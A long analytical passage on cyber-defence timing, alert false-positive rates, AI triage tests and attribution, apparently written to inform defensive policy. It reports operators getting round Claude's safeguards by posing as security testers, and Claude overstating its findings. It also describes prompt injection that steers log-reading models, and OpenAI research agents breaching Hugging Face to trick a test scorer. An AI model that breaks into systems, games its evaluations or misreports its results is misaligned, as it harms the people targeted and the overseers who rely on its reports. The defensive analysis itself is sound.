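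The Clock also projects an average of one minute in 2028 by extending a curve, but errors in the early data affect the curve's slope. Jericho doubts that such data can support the prediction, though he agrees that language models could speed up the writing of exploits considerably.

Even if the forecast came true, it would apply only to the flaws that attackers exploit, which are a small minority of all flaws. It would put pressure on decisions about installing patches, switching off exposed services and watching for break-ins through unreported flaws.

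### From first access to spread

Security companies call the time between an intruder's first access and the move to a second system "breakout time". The blog flyingpenguin quotes figures from the vendor CrowdStrike of 29 minutes on average and 27 seconds in the fastest case. CrowdStrike bases these on monitoring its own customers, and outsiders cannot inspect the sample. Hutchins accepts both numbers but rejects CrowdStrike's figure of 89 per cent for AI-enabled attacks. The blog calls this inconsistent because all three figures come from the same source.

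Breakout times were falling before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, which Hutchins takes as a sign that AI did not cause the trend. flyingpenguin replies that programmers could already use AI coding tools in 2021, so Hutchins's "before AI" period is somewhat too long. Neither date shows why breakout times fell.

The average can make intruders seem slower or faster than they are. If half of them took five minutes and the other half took 53, the average would still be 29 minutes, but an approval that arrived after ten minutes would be too late for the first half and 43 minutes early for the second. The average also leaves out intruders who never reached a second machine, including any whom defenders stopped first. Reaching a second machine does not itself do damage, although each further machine makes the intruder harder to remove.

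Twenty-nine minutes is enough time for an analyst who is already at a screen and has the authority to isolate a machine, but not for a procedure that begins by waking a manager. When an attack spreads in 27 seconds, no approval procedure is fast enough, and only a measure already in place, such as a segmented network or an automatic quarantine rule, can prevent the spread.

### From access to damage

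Some worms encrypt files as soon as they reach a machine, so containment can save only the machines they have not yet reached. Intruders who want particular information need longer, because they have to find it.

Some of the most detailed timings for a real attack by AI come from Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). In mid-September 2025, the AI company detected a group using its model Claude to break into organisations. It describes the group as sponsored by the Chinese state. The operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms testing their clients' defences. They also split the attack into small tasks that each looked innocent.

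Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. It mapped the targets' networks, found weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, tried stolen credentials on other systems and sorted stolen data by its value to an intelligence service. At its peak it made several requests a second. People chose the targets and later made three main decisions: whether to go from studying a network to attacking it, whether to use stolen credentials to move further in, and which data to take.

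The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins. Claude often overstated its results, reporting credentials that did not work and presenting public information as secret discoveries, so the operators had to check its output.

In one worked example, finding a weakness, exploiting it and exploring the network behind it took one to four hours of AI work and two to ten minutes of a person's time. In a second, extracting a database took a further two to six hours of AI work and five to 20 minutes of a person's time. The combined total is three to ten hours for the AI and seven to 30 minutes for people, so people account for less than 5 per cent of the working time at either end of the range. The attackers kept a human in the loop at their most important decisions, and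 this added very little working time. However, the figures exclude any hours when the AI waited for someone to return to the keyboard.

Outsiders have had to take most of this on trust. Maschmeyer cites researchers who found it odd that Anthropic published no technical traces for other defenders to look for, and he notes that a company selling an AI model may want to advertise its power. He also sees the low success rate as support for his theory, because the group relied on well-known tools that a well-equipped defender can recognise. A spy who needed one particular target would probably have failed. The low success rate is less reassuring for defenders as a group, since a state that can try 30 organisations with little effort may be content to breach a handful.

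### The UK network tests

Tests on simulated networks show how much the models have improved since then. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, builds these networks and measures how far a model gets without human help. In April 2026, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a 32-step attack on a simulation of a small, weakly defended company network. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed an average of 22 steps per attempt.

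On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) presented results from Zero Energy, the hardest network the institute had built, which has stronger security controls and no deliberate way in. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), it represents a company network whose design had been through a security review. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra compromised it in all 12 attempts. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra did so in 11 and that an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped the twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

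The fastest run took five hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). A setup error had given the model a head start by granting it extra access. OpenAI's usual safeguards against misuse were off, and no security team was watching.

The result shows that models can now reliably find and follow a route that nobody planted for them through a reasonably well-protected network. This counts against the view that AI helps only with simple attacks. At $50 a run, somebody with an unrestricted model of this quality could attack 100 such networks in one afternoon for about $5,000, and each network's security team would have to notice the attack.

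It is much weaker evidence of speed against defenders who respond. Even in the fastest run, a team that spotted the model after an hour would have had more than four hours left to disconnect it. The model also had no defenders to hide from. AISI has acknowledged that its earlier networks lacked active defenders and imposed no penalty for setting off alerts. An attacker who must stay quiet may have to work more slowly, as Maschmeyer argues, though a model that expected discovery might rush to do its damage first. A useful next test would put a security team on the network, vary the approval rules it works under and record how often it contained the model in time.

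The NCSC called the result "a significant step up in cyber capability", according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). It advised organisations to expose less to the internet and to install patches within hours. Sceptics favour preventive measures like these, which don't depend on how fast anyone can approve a response.

### From detection to containment

The time from detection to containment is the only one of the four intervals that the defender largely controls, and good public data on it seem scarce. The known cases vary widely. Flood filters act within seconds, while the US agency that missed its first alert in 2024 did not notice the intrusion for three weeks.

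In that case the approval step was irrelevant, because no one had reached it. An organisation checking whether human approval is too slow should therefore split this interval into the time taken to read the alert, understand it and get permission. If an alert waits six hours, takes 20 minutes to investigate and needs five minutes for approval, removing the approval saves just over 1 per cent of the total. Sorting alerts better or adding a night shift would save far more time.

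Whether a person has time to approve containment depends on adding the intervals up:

time to detect + time to read and understand + time to approve < time to damage

Suppose an intruder needs three hours to reach the customer database. If software detects the break-in after 40 minutes, and an analyst reads the alert 30 minutes later and takes 20 minutes to understand it, 90 minutes remain to approve a response. If detection takes two hours and 50 minutes, the same analyst would read the alert too late, though software might still act in the last ten minutes. Late detection is therefore the best argument for automatic containment, but it is also a sign that the defender has a more basic problem.

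### Which decisions are pressed for time

The deadlines vary so much between decisions that a single rule about human approval would suit few of them. The times below are rough and assume that somebody is on duty.

| Decision | What sets the deadline | Time a person may have |
|---|---|---|
| Filter a traffic flood | The target's capacity | Seconds, though some floods last for hours |
| Block a self-spreading worm | Its arrival at the next machine | Seconds to minutes |
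| Isolate a machine after a break-in | Spread inside the network | Often tens of minutes, sometimes seconds |
| Stop the theft of a database | The intruder's search for it | Hours in the campaign that Anthropic disclosed |
| Install a patch | The flaw's first exploitation | Hours to weeks, or none if attackers found the flaw first |
| Name the attacker publicly | Politics and diplomacy | Days or longer |
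| Retaliate | The purpose of the retaliation | Usually days or longer |

Most of the urgent decisions are about containment on the defender's own network, and many of them are reversible. The sceptics have shown that a fixed rule or a better-built network can often contain an attack without an AI agent, but they have not shown that people can make these decisions in time. When the deadline is hours away, a person can decide, provided that the alert reaches someone with the authority to act.

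None of the four intervals sets a deadline for retaliation, because a defender can usually stop an attack by cutting the connection. Retaliation could be urgent in a war, for instance if a commander had to disable an air-defence network before aircraft arrived. Even then, most of the work would have to be done beforehand. Lohn suggests that states place cyber capabilities in each other's infrastructure during peacetime because an attack takes so long to prepare. A government that spends months getting into a foreign network can use that time to decide who may order an attack.

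## How reliably machines recognise an attack

A fast response is useful only if an attack is under way. Because attacks are so rare, a detector can classify almost every event correctly and still be wrong nearly every time it raises an alarm. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Stefan Axelsson (2000) calculated how low a detector's false-alarm rate must be before anyone can rely on its alarms.

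### Why most alarms are false

Axelsson imagines a small organisation with a few dozen computers, which write 1,000,000 log entries a day. Two intrusions a day leave ten entries each, so 20 entries are hostile. Suppose that a detector catches all 20 and wrongly flags only 0.1 per cent of the others. It still flags about 1,000 harmless entries, so the chance that any one alarm is true is

20 / (20 + 1,000) ≈ 2 per cent

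To be right two times in three, the detector could wrongly flag only one harmless entry in 100,000, or about ten a day:

20 / (20 + 10) ≈ 67 per cent

The general formula follows from Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence:

*p* = (*b* × *d*) / (*b* × *d* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

Here *p* is the probability that an alarm is true, and *b* is the base rate, the share of all events that are hostile. The detector catches a share *d* of the hostile events and wrongly flags a share *f* of the harmless ones. When *b* is tiny, *f* affects *p* far more than *d* does. If the better detector caught only 14 of the 20 hostile entries, 58 per cent of its alarms would still be true.

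People tend to overlook the base rate, which is the fallacy in Axelsson's title. In his example, a medical test is 99 per cent accurate and one person in 10,000 has the disease. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1 per cent chance of being ill.

Axelsson did not expect the problem to ease, because faster computers produce more records without attracting proportionately more attacks. Recent figures from a working security operations centre suggest he was right. Yang, Chen and colleagues studied the centre's alerts in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (2024), and *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) summarises their results. The centre received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. Successful attacks produced 0.01 per cent of these, or between two and 13 a day. Another 27 per cent came from failed attempts, and 49 per cent were correct matches on activity that had a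 legitimate business reason. More precise pattern-matching would not remove that last group, because the software had matched the pattern correctly and lacked only the reason for the activity.

A second signal can make an alarm much more reliable. In Axelsson's example, the odds that a random log entry is hostile are about 1 to 50,000, and an alarm from the first detector raises them to 1 to 50. If a second detector of the same quality also flags the entry, and its mistakes are independent of the first one's, the odds become 20 to 1, or about 95 per cent. But real detectors seldom make independent mistakes. A bulk file migration, like the one in Kang and colleagues' example, could trigger a false alarm from both.

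Roelofs (2024) tested a model that combined weak signals from the alerts of a business with more than 50,000 employees. The model found all 592 attacks in the data, with only two false positives. Other organisations have seen smaller gains from adding up related alerts before alerting an analyst. *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* (2026) cites one security operations centre where the share of true alerts rose from 7 to 33 per cent, so about two in three were still false.

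### When an alarm justifies automatic action

Software may still be right to act on an alarm that is probably false, if a mistake costs little and an attack would cost a lot. Let *H* be the harm that acting at once avoids if the alarm is true, and *C* the cost of acting if it is false. On average, acting at once is worthwhile if

*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *C*

Dividing both sides by *p* × *C* gives

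*H* / *C* > (1 − *p*) / *p*

For the first detector, *p* is 20/1,020, so the right-hand side is 1,000/20, or 50, and the harm avoided must exceed about 50 times the harm a mistake causes. For the better detector, it must exceed only half the harm a mistake causes.

*H* is usually much less than the total damage an attack could do. If an analyst would deal with the alarm within ten minutes, *H* includes only the harm that automatic action prevents by not waiting those ten minutes. *C* depends mainly on how quickly staff can undo the action. If isolating a laptop by mistake wastes $100 of its owner's time, then at 2 per cent, isolation is worthwhile if it avoids more than $5,000 of harm, which is plausible when ransomware may be about to spread. If disconnecting an online shop by mistake costs $200,000, the harm avoided has to exceed $10 million.

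The test covers one alarm at a time, which can be misleading. In an organisation with 50 computers, acting on 1,000 false alarms a day could mean isolating each computer 20 times a day. Each isolation might pass the test on its own, but together they would stop all work. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* notes that acting on every signal is expensive, while ignoring the signals makes the detector useless. It proposes policies that set how long to wait for further evidence before responding.

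Retaliation scores poorly on every term in the test. *H* is small because cutting the connection usually stops the attack, and *C* is large because harm to outsiders is hard to undo. *p* is also lower, because the alarm must be true and the target correct. If the alarm has a two-in-three chance of being true, and a defender under attack has a two-in-three chance of picking the right target, *p* is 44 per cent.

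### Tests of language models on alerts

A language model might do better than a simple detector by investigating each alert as an analyst would. Published tests show that some models sort alerts well, but most tests contain far more attacks than a real queue does.

*Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) tested language models on alerts from two public collections of network traffic. In one set, five of the 35 alerts were real. GPT-5 recognised four of the five and dismissed all 30 false ones, while the smaller and older GPT-4o-mini wrongly flagged 16 of the 30. In the other set, 50 of the 100 alerts were real. Claude Sonnet 4.5 caught all 50 but also mistook four false alerts for attacks. Samples this small cannot establish a low error rate. A model that wrongly flags one harmless alert in 20 would still dismiss all 30 false alerts in the first set about a fifth of the time.

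Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, built a test closer to an analyst's job. The model receives one alert and has to decide what to look up in the surrounding logs before closing the alert or passing it on. The logs came from a four-day recording that included a staged attack, and 225 of the 1,247 alerts (18 per cent) came from the attack. GPT-4.1 missed at least 40 per cent of these attack alerts under each of five common ways of organising its reasoning. It often treated a search that found nothing as evidence that nothing had happened. Having the model check its own answers made the results worse. In one version, it corrected 25 wrong decisions but changed 132 correct ones to wrong ones.

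Their own system, AIDA, divides the work between several agents. One investigates an alert and commits to a conclusion, another challenges it without seeing the first agent's reasoning, and a third decides. AIDA requires stronger evidence to close an alert than to pass it on. It missed 3.1 per cent of the attack alerts, and 95 per cent of the alerts it passed on were real.

However, the test was easier than those results suggest. Two rules about web server errors produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts, and neither fired on anything harmless in the sample. Forwarding every alert from those two rules and closing the rest would have caught those 220 with no false positives, slightly better than AIDA's 218 with 12. Nobody would have known to do this beforehand, but AIDA's high score is still weak evidence of skill at difficult cases. In a second scenario, the attacks were more varied and produced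 20 of the 337 alerts. AIDA caught 19 of those 20 and wrongly forwarded two harmless alerts.

Whether 18 per cent is a realistic share depends on what counts as an attack. Most attack alerts in the main test came from scans for weaknesses, and failed attempts made up 27 per cent of the queue that Yang and colleagues studied. But a failed scan does not justify isolating a machine, so the relevant alerts for that decision are the 0.01 per cent that came from successful attacks.

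The table applies the error rates from these tests to a queue in which one alert in 10,000 is real. For comparison, it includes the rates that *SIR-Bench* (2026), another test of AI investigators, gives for experienced human analysts.

| Who sorts the alerts | Attacks caught | Harmless alerts wrongly passed on | Share of passed-on alerts that were real in the test | The same share if one alert in 10,000 is real |
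|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, on the set of 100 | 100% | 8% | 93% | About 1 in 800 |
| AIDA, main test | 97% | 1.2% | 95% | About 1 in 120 |
| Human analysts | 85–90% | 20–30% | No test | About 1 in 2,200 to 1 in 3,500 |

These error rates may not hold in a real queue, which contains different kinds of harmless activity. Even so, AIDA would have to make about 120 times fewer mistakes on harmless alerts for half of the alerts it flags to be real attacks. Human analysts' error rates are worse, so a check by an analyst who has only the same information as the software will not make a doubtful alarm much more reliable.

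The most recent of these tests, *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026), used a current model. It simulated a company with 200 people and about 415,000 events a day, modelled on what Google has published about its own systems. When a Gemini 4 model sorted the alerts from ordinary detection software, false positives fell from 33 a day to about three. But the model also closed every alert for 12 of the 39 attacks that the software had found, and a smaller Gemini model did the same for 17 of them, so no analyst would have seen those attacks.

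Canale then restricted what the model could decide. Fixed rules sent the most serious alerts straight to analysts, and the model could close the rest only if it reported at least 90 per cent confidence. He also improved the detection software that fed the model. The whole system found 61 per cent of the attacks with about six false positives a day, and the model missed none of the 25 attacks that depended on its verdict. In three fresh simulations, it missed four of 23. Against types of attack for which nobody had tuned the rules, the system found only 17 per cent.

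A model's stated confidence was sometimes a poor safeguard. Small models that Canale trained for the task output 90 per cent confidence for every answer, right or wrong. A company should therefore estimate *p* from the results of past alarms.

Canale acknowledges that his simulations contain far more attacks than a real company would see, about 49 a day in those that tested the language models. He also tried his methods on 58 days of real login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, which include a known exercise by friendly attackers. With a limit of 100 false positives a day, the methods detected the exercise only once. Login records alone are limited evidence, but many organisations have little else.

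### Tests of software that contains intrusions

Software that responds to an attack also has to choose the right target. *OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) tested four models on simulated intrusions that began with a deceptive email. The models could search logs, isolate machines, block web domains and reset accounts while the attacker kept advancing for up to 15 steps. Each model played 40 episodes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 took at least one wrong containment action in 45 per cent of its episodes, and GPT-5.2 in 82.5 per cent.

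The four models identified the real threat whenever they acted, but they often acted against something harmless as well. GPT-5.2 typically started containment at the fourth step. Each model checked trustworthy evidence about the target before at most 54 per cent of its actions. Newer models have since replaced all four, so these figures are a poor guide to current products. The test's overall score is also of little use to buyers, because it limits the penalty for wrong actions. DeepSeek 3.2 came first despite acting wrongly in 65 per cent of episodes, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which took the fewest wrong actions, came last.

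Every episode contained a real intrusion, so the results show how models overreact during an attack but not how often they would act on a network that was not under attack.

*A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues, 2026) used a more realistic network of 37 virtual machines (software copies of computers), with simulated employees and an automated attacker. The defending agents had learned by trial and error in a simulator, where they lost points both for letting the attacker in and for disrupting work. In the test, they could shut down a machine or cut it off from other parts of the network.

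A simple program that acted on every alert blocked the attacker but disrupted a lot of legitimate work. One of the programs trained with machine learning consistently performed better overall. Five people experienced in reading logs did better still, and they handled false positives better than any of the programs. However, the group was small, and every run included an attack, which made alarms more likely to be true than on an ordinary day. The attacker also needed about two hours to reach its goals, which gave people time to think.

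In Canale's simulation, automatic containment stopped 17 attacks, with a median time of 8.9 minutes, and left people six reviews a day. When a person reviewed every alert, the defence stopped 32 attacks, with a median time of 28.7 minutes, but this required 76 reviews a day.

Two of the software's 16 actions a day hit harmless activity, so it was right seven times in eight. Its actions would prevent more harm than they caused if each correct one prevented, on average, more than a seventh of the harm done by a mistake. This favourable result depends on the number of attacks. If attacks were 100 times rarer and harmless activity stayed the same, the software would still make two mistakes a day but would act correctly only about once a week. Each correct action would then have to prevent more than about 14 times the harm done by a mistake.

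### How attackers can cause mistakes

An attacker can make a detector perform worse than it did in tests, most simply by looking normal. An intruder who uses a stolen password and the computer's own administrative tools does little that stands out, and *Cutting the Fuse* (2025) notes that this is often a problem for methods that rank alerts by how unusual they are. Axelsson warned that an attacker could also gradually train an anomaly detector to classify hostile activity as normal.

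When defenders add an exception to silence false alarms about a backup program, they may also hide an intruder whose activity resembles a backup. *The Exclusion Ratchet* finds that such exceptions accumulate in sets of detection rules and tend to stay there.

Planted decoys have the opposite effect, because they add alarms. Axelsson's better detector raises 30 alarms a day, of which 20 are true. If an intruder sets off another 1,000 as a distraction, only about 2 per cent of the total are true, and the detector becomes as unhelpful as the worse one. Axelsson traces the idea to a 1948 work on burglar alarms, which noted that guards used to false alarms are less likely to take a real one seriously.

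Language models that read logs are open to another kind of manipulation, because attackers write some of what the models read, such as emails and file names. In Barnes's tests, crude instructions to ignore the evidence influenced the models' actions in at most 7 per cent of episodes, but instructions that fitted the situation did so in 15 to 25 per cent.

Canale found that the most effective text offered an innocent explanation for the activity and gave no instructions. When an automated attacker could see the model's verdict and try again, it got the smaller Gemini model to close 56 per cent of the targeted cases within eight attempts. The Gemini 4 model closed 17 per cent at the first attempt and no more after three further tries. Telling a model to treat log text only as data does not help much, because a false explanation is also data. Checking the explanation against a record the attacker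 cannot edit is a better defence. Canale's full system missed none of the seven attacks that the automated attacker tried to hide, because each had also raised an alert the attacker could not influence.

Companies can also buy filters that look for planted instructions, but these raise false alarms too. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) tested a range of filters on harmless output from the tools that AI agents use. The share they flagged ranged from none to more than 90 per cent. One filter flagged 30 per cent of the outputs in a test, which would have stopped 69 per cent of the agent's tasks, because a single task can involve several outputs.

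Past results are a poor guide when an intruder sets off an automatic response to cause an outage. Software that has isolated machines correctly 90 per cent of the time may even be right that an attack is under way, but the intruder will have picked the machine whose loss would do the most damage. For any action an outsider could trigger, the company should therefore use the worst plausible value of *C* in the cost test rather than the average.

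### Outages that looked like attacks

On 18 November 2025, many websites that rely on Cloudflare began showing error pages. Its engineers at first wrongly suspected an attack by a huge flood of traffic, according to its chief executive, Prince (2025), in *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*. They suspected this because the network kept recovering and then failing again, which is unusual for an internal fault, and because there had recently been a series of large floods. Another reason was that Cloudflare's status page, which runs entirely outside the company's own network, coincidentally went down too.

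The fault was in a file that Cloudflare's software uses to distinguish automated visitors, or bots, from people. A change to database permissions had doubled the file's size, making it too large for the software to handle. The database produced a new copy every five minutes, sometimes good and sometimes bad, so the failures came and went. The first errors reached customers at 11:28, and engineers had fixed the main problem by 14:30.

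Some customers were on an older version of the software, which kept running but scored every visitor as a bot. Any of these customers who blocked bots automatically would have turned away real people, because their blocking rules worked as intended but relied on faulty scores.

In July 2024, CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers with an update meant to help its security software recognise new attack techniques. CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary* (2024) reports that the update contained 21 data fields where the program expected 20, and computers crashed when the program tried to read the extra one. Four earlier updates of the same kind had worked. According to CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the company's checking software had allowed for 21 fields, and no test covered the situation that caused the crash. It took ten days for about 99 per cent of the affected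 software to come back online.

An error in software with deep access to many computers can affect all of them at once, and this cost is easy to leave out of *C*. The case illustrates it, although no detector had mistaken harmless activity for an attack. CrowdStrike now releases such updates in stages and gives customers more control over when they install them. A company could introduce automatic responses in the same way, starting with a few unimportant machines.

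In November 2026, a run of outages in the United States prompted widespread speculation. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) lists the main ones. Microsoft's email and workplace services failed on 11 November, and two days later a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration caused the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years. JPMorgan Chase had payment delays on 16 November, and Apple and the National Security Agency (NSA) had outages the next day. The government and the companies said there was no evidence that the outages were connected or that a cyberattack had caused them.

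Defensive work contributed to at least one of the outages. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that the NSA's systems had failed to restart properly after staff patched newly discovered flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use. Microsoft traced its outage partly to a hidden defect in a network fix from the summer.

Whittaker (2026), a journalist who has covered cybersecurity for more than a decade, writes in *Outages keep piling up. Or are we just noticing them more?* that one of the first questions he hears about any big outage is whether it was an attack. The answer, he writes, is almost always no. Real attacks can be much less visible. That month, the public learned from a newspaper that someone had breached an unclassified CIA system.

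## Why recognising an attack does not reveal who made it

Software can correctly detect an attack without reliably identifying who is behind it. Defenders have little need to know the attacker's identity to contain the attack, but a public accusation or a counterattack requires evidence of who was responsible, which the defender's own alarms rarely provide.

### From the break-in to the culprit

*Attributing Cyber Attacks* (Rid and Buchanan, 2014) describes attribution as a gradual reduction of uncertainty at three levels.

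At the technical level, investigators ask how the intruder got in and what they did once inside. They can often answer with confidence from logs, malicious files and network addresses.

At the operational level, investigators ask what sort of operation the attack was, how much preparation it took and which earlier attacks it resembles. Building Stuxnet required hard-to-get details of the Iranian centrifuges it damaged, and probably a set of real centrifuges for testing. Few governments could have managed that, and almost certainly no private group could have.

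At the strategic level, officials ask who is responsible for an attack and why they did it. Forensic evidence seldom settles these questions. A cyber attack that causes a small power cut could be a warning, a failed attempt at something much larger, or an accident during reconnaissance.

Confidence usually falls from one level to the next. Suppose that analysts are 95 per cent sure which malware an intruder used. If they are right, they are 80 per cent sure that a certain group deployed it, and if that is also right, they are 70 per cent sure that a government directed the group. The chance that the whole account is true is

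0.95 × 0.80 × 0.70 ≈ 53 per cent

A minister who heard only the first figure would be badly misled.

Better answers at the higher levels of attribution usually come from outside the victim's network. In 1998, investigators discovered that foreign spies had broken into the Pentagon, NASA and several universities, in a campaign later called Moonlight Maze. The FBI struggled to identify who was responsible from the digital evidence alone. Military intelligence staff then added intercepted communications, human sources and old aerial images of suspect buildings, which they checked for newly installed communications equipment. Together, this evidence pointed to the Russian government with reasonable certainty.

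Private investigators can sometimes do something similar. In 2014, a researcher at the security company CrowdStrike started with an intruder's online nickname, "cpyy". Registration records linked the nickname to a man called Chen Ping, whose online photo album included pictures of his office. Details in the pictures led the researcher to a Chinese military headquarters in Shanghai.

Software can speed up much of the technical work by comparing a malicious file with millions of known ones, finding code that two attacks share and merging events from many logs into one timeline. Language models can also read code and reports. At Hugging Face, one deciphered most of the instructions the intruder had encrypted.

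Naming the attacker is harder to automate. In *On Technique Identification and Threat-Actor Attribution using LLMs and Embedding Models*, Guru, Moss and Kochenderfer (2025) had GPT-4 extract attackers' techniques from written reports and used them to train a program that predicts which group was responsible. GPT-4's lists matched those of human analysts poorly, although the program still beat a simple baseline. A current model would probably extract the techniques much better. But a program like this chooses only among groups already profiled, so it could not have correctly identified the attacker in the Hugging Face intrusion.

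Rid and Buchanan argue that no technical routine can fully automate attribution. They wrote before modern language models existed, but their main reason, that the decisive evidence is often missing from the logs, still holds. An intelligence agency may have that evidence but refuse to share it to avoid losing the source.

Political leaders also have to decide how much evidence is enough, which depends on how they plan to respond. A private warning to another government requires less evidence than a military strike. Prejudice can also distort judgements about who was responsible. In an invented example, Saudi investigators discover that local Shia activists carried out an attack and assume, without much evidence, that Iran ordered it. A language model that received only those investigators' notes might well repeat the assumption.

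Attackers can't count on staying anonymous, however. Egloff, in *Publicly attributing cyber attacks*, observes that states have become better at attribution and have identified who was behind much of the significant activity, though the work remains tedious. For automatic retaliation, the main difficulty is time. Rid and Buchanan warn that the less time investigators have, the worse their answer will be, and that political events may move faster than the investigation.

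### Teenagers in California and a forged fingerprint

In February 1998, intruders broke into unclassified US military computers while the United States was preparing for possible air strikes on Iraq. Some of the traffic came through an internet provider in the United Arab Emirates. Officials suspected Iraq, and John Hamre, the deputy defence secretary, reportedly warned President Clinton that these might be the first shots of a cyber war. Within weeks, investigators, who called the case Solar Sunrise, had traced the intrusions to two teenagers in California, who had help from an 18-year-old Israeli, Ehud Tenenbaum.

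The traffic had passed through the Gulf, and nobody had faked the technical evidence. Officials made their mistake at the strategic level, because the timing and route fitted an enemy they already had in mind. A quick counterattack on the Emirati provider would have damaged a business in a friendly country because two boys had sent traffic through it.

The Olympic Destroyer malware was designed to mislead investigators about who made it. It struck during the opening ceremony of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea, on 9 February 2018, wiping computers and disrupting the Wi-Fi and the event's website. North Korea was an obvious suspect. The code also seemed to point there. Microsoft's programming tools add a hidden record to finished programs describing how they were built, and the record in Olympic Destroyer exactly matched one in malware from Lazarus, a North Korean group.

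Researchers at the security company Kaspersky then noticed that the record described older programming tools than the ones that had produced the rest of the file. Somebody had copied the record from the Lazarus malware. Other companies found similarities to code from Chinese and Russian groups. By the end of the month, The Washington Post had reported that US intelligence officials blamed Russian military intelligence, the GRU. In October 2020, US prosecutors charged six GRU officers over this and other attacks.

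A program that compared such records would have found a perfect match and identified the wrong country. More computing power would not have helped unless the program also checked the evidence for inconsistencies. The attackers had presumably guessed what investigators would look for, so an automatic system that struck whoever the match identified would have let them choose its target.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

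In the July 2026 Hugging Face case, it took a week after the last attack to find out who was responsible, even though nobody had forged evidence to mislead the company and nobody there seems to have jumped to a conclusion.

Hugging Face's technical timeline, whose summary is quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), dates the first of the roughly 17,600 recovered actions to 02:28 UTC on 9 July and the last to 14:14 on 13 July. According to Fortune (2026), most failed. The campaign began on third parties' systems, where the attacker took over a program running on a cloud service and used it as a base. OpenAI's later technical report dates the breach of Hugging Face's own production systems to 11–13 July.

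On 10 July, an AI agent found the credentials of 14 Hugging Face users, left exposed in a public dataset. The next day, agents uploaded datasets that made Hugging Face's servers reveal internal files and then run the agents' commands. Within 13 hours of running code in a single process, the agents had administrator-level access across several groups of servers. They ran code on 41 of the company's data-processing workers and downloaded four private code repositories. On 13 July they altered code in a private repository and opened a draft request to merge the change, which never reached a live product.

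Hugging Face found that the intruder had opened only five customer datasets, all apparently connected with tests of AI models' hacking skills. Rid and Buchanan note that stolen credit card numbers suggest criminals and stolen military plans suggest spies. In hindsight, the choice of datasets was a strong clue to the intruder's identity, because few people have a reason to steal the answers to these tests.

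Hugging Face detected the intrusion through AI-assisted sorting of alerts, but when it disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, it still did not know which AI model the attacker had used. The attacker's system appeared to be built on software for security research. The attacker might have bypassed the safeguards on a commercial model or downloaded a model that had none. The attacker was still anonymous on 20 July, when Axios covered the disclosure in *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026).

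Meanwhile, OpenAI was worried that it might be a victim. OpenAI says it contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, as a customer, to ask whether the breach had affected its data. Two days later, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI's staff to unusual activity in their research systems. They linked it to a test of their models' hacking skills but saw no connection with Hugging Face.

On 20 July, OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials in files that the agents had stored in an outside account, and contacted Hugging Face. The company replied that it had already replaced two of the credentials while responding to the attack, and that it had also found the same outside account and the name of an OpenAI server during its investigation. OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that its own models had carried out the attack.

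Each company held part of the evidence. The server name alone would not have shown who was responsible, because attackers often route their traffic through machines they have broken into, and OpenAI could easily have been another victim. Both companies could recognise the credentials, which linked the cases. Software had found most of the evidence, but the security teams connected it by talking to each other.

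OpenAI was partly to blame for its ignorance. On 27 June, a monitoring tool had raised an alarm about scanning inside the research systems. Responders traced the scanning to a test of the same kind, and on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have prompted a faster response.

The table compares what Hugging Face reported on 16 July with what the various investigators had established by 26 August.

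| Level | 16 July | 26 August |
|---|---|---|
| Technical: how did the intruder get in? | Through a malicious dataset that exploited two weaknesses in data processing | The same, with detailed timings and the source of the stolen credentials |
| Operational: what kind of operation was it? | An autonomous agent system running an unknown model | About 700 agents, mostly running an unreleased OpenAI research model |
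| Strategic: who was responsible, and why? | Unknown | OpenAI, which had not intended it; the agents were trying to do well in a test |

The figure of 700 comes from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations that OpenAI asked to examine the agents' behaviour. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that METR and Redwood also examined the motive. They found that the agents had already worked out how to produce answers, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to trick the automatic scorer into accepting them. In July, OpenAI had said that the models broke in to obtain the test's solutions.

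METR and Redwood reached this conclusion using about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. Investigators rarely have such a direct record of what an attacker was trying to do, and without one they have to infer intent from behaviour. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's timeline, told Fortune that whenever the agent issued a destructive command to the company's cloud systems, it asked them only to simulate the command. He took this as a sign that the agent wasn't trying to break anything. That was a reasonable reading, but a saboteur preparing for a later attack might also have simulated the commands first.

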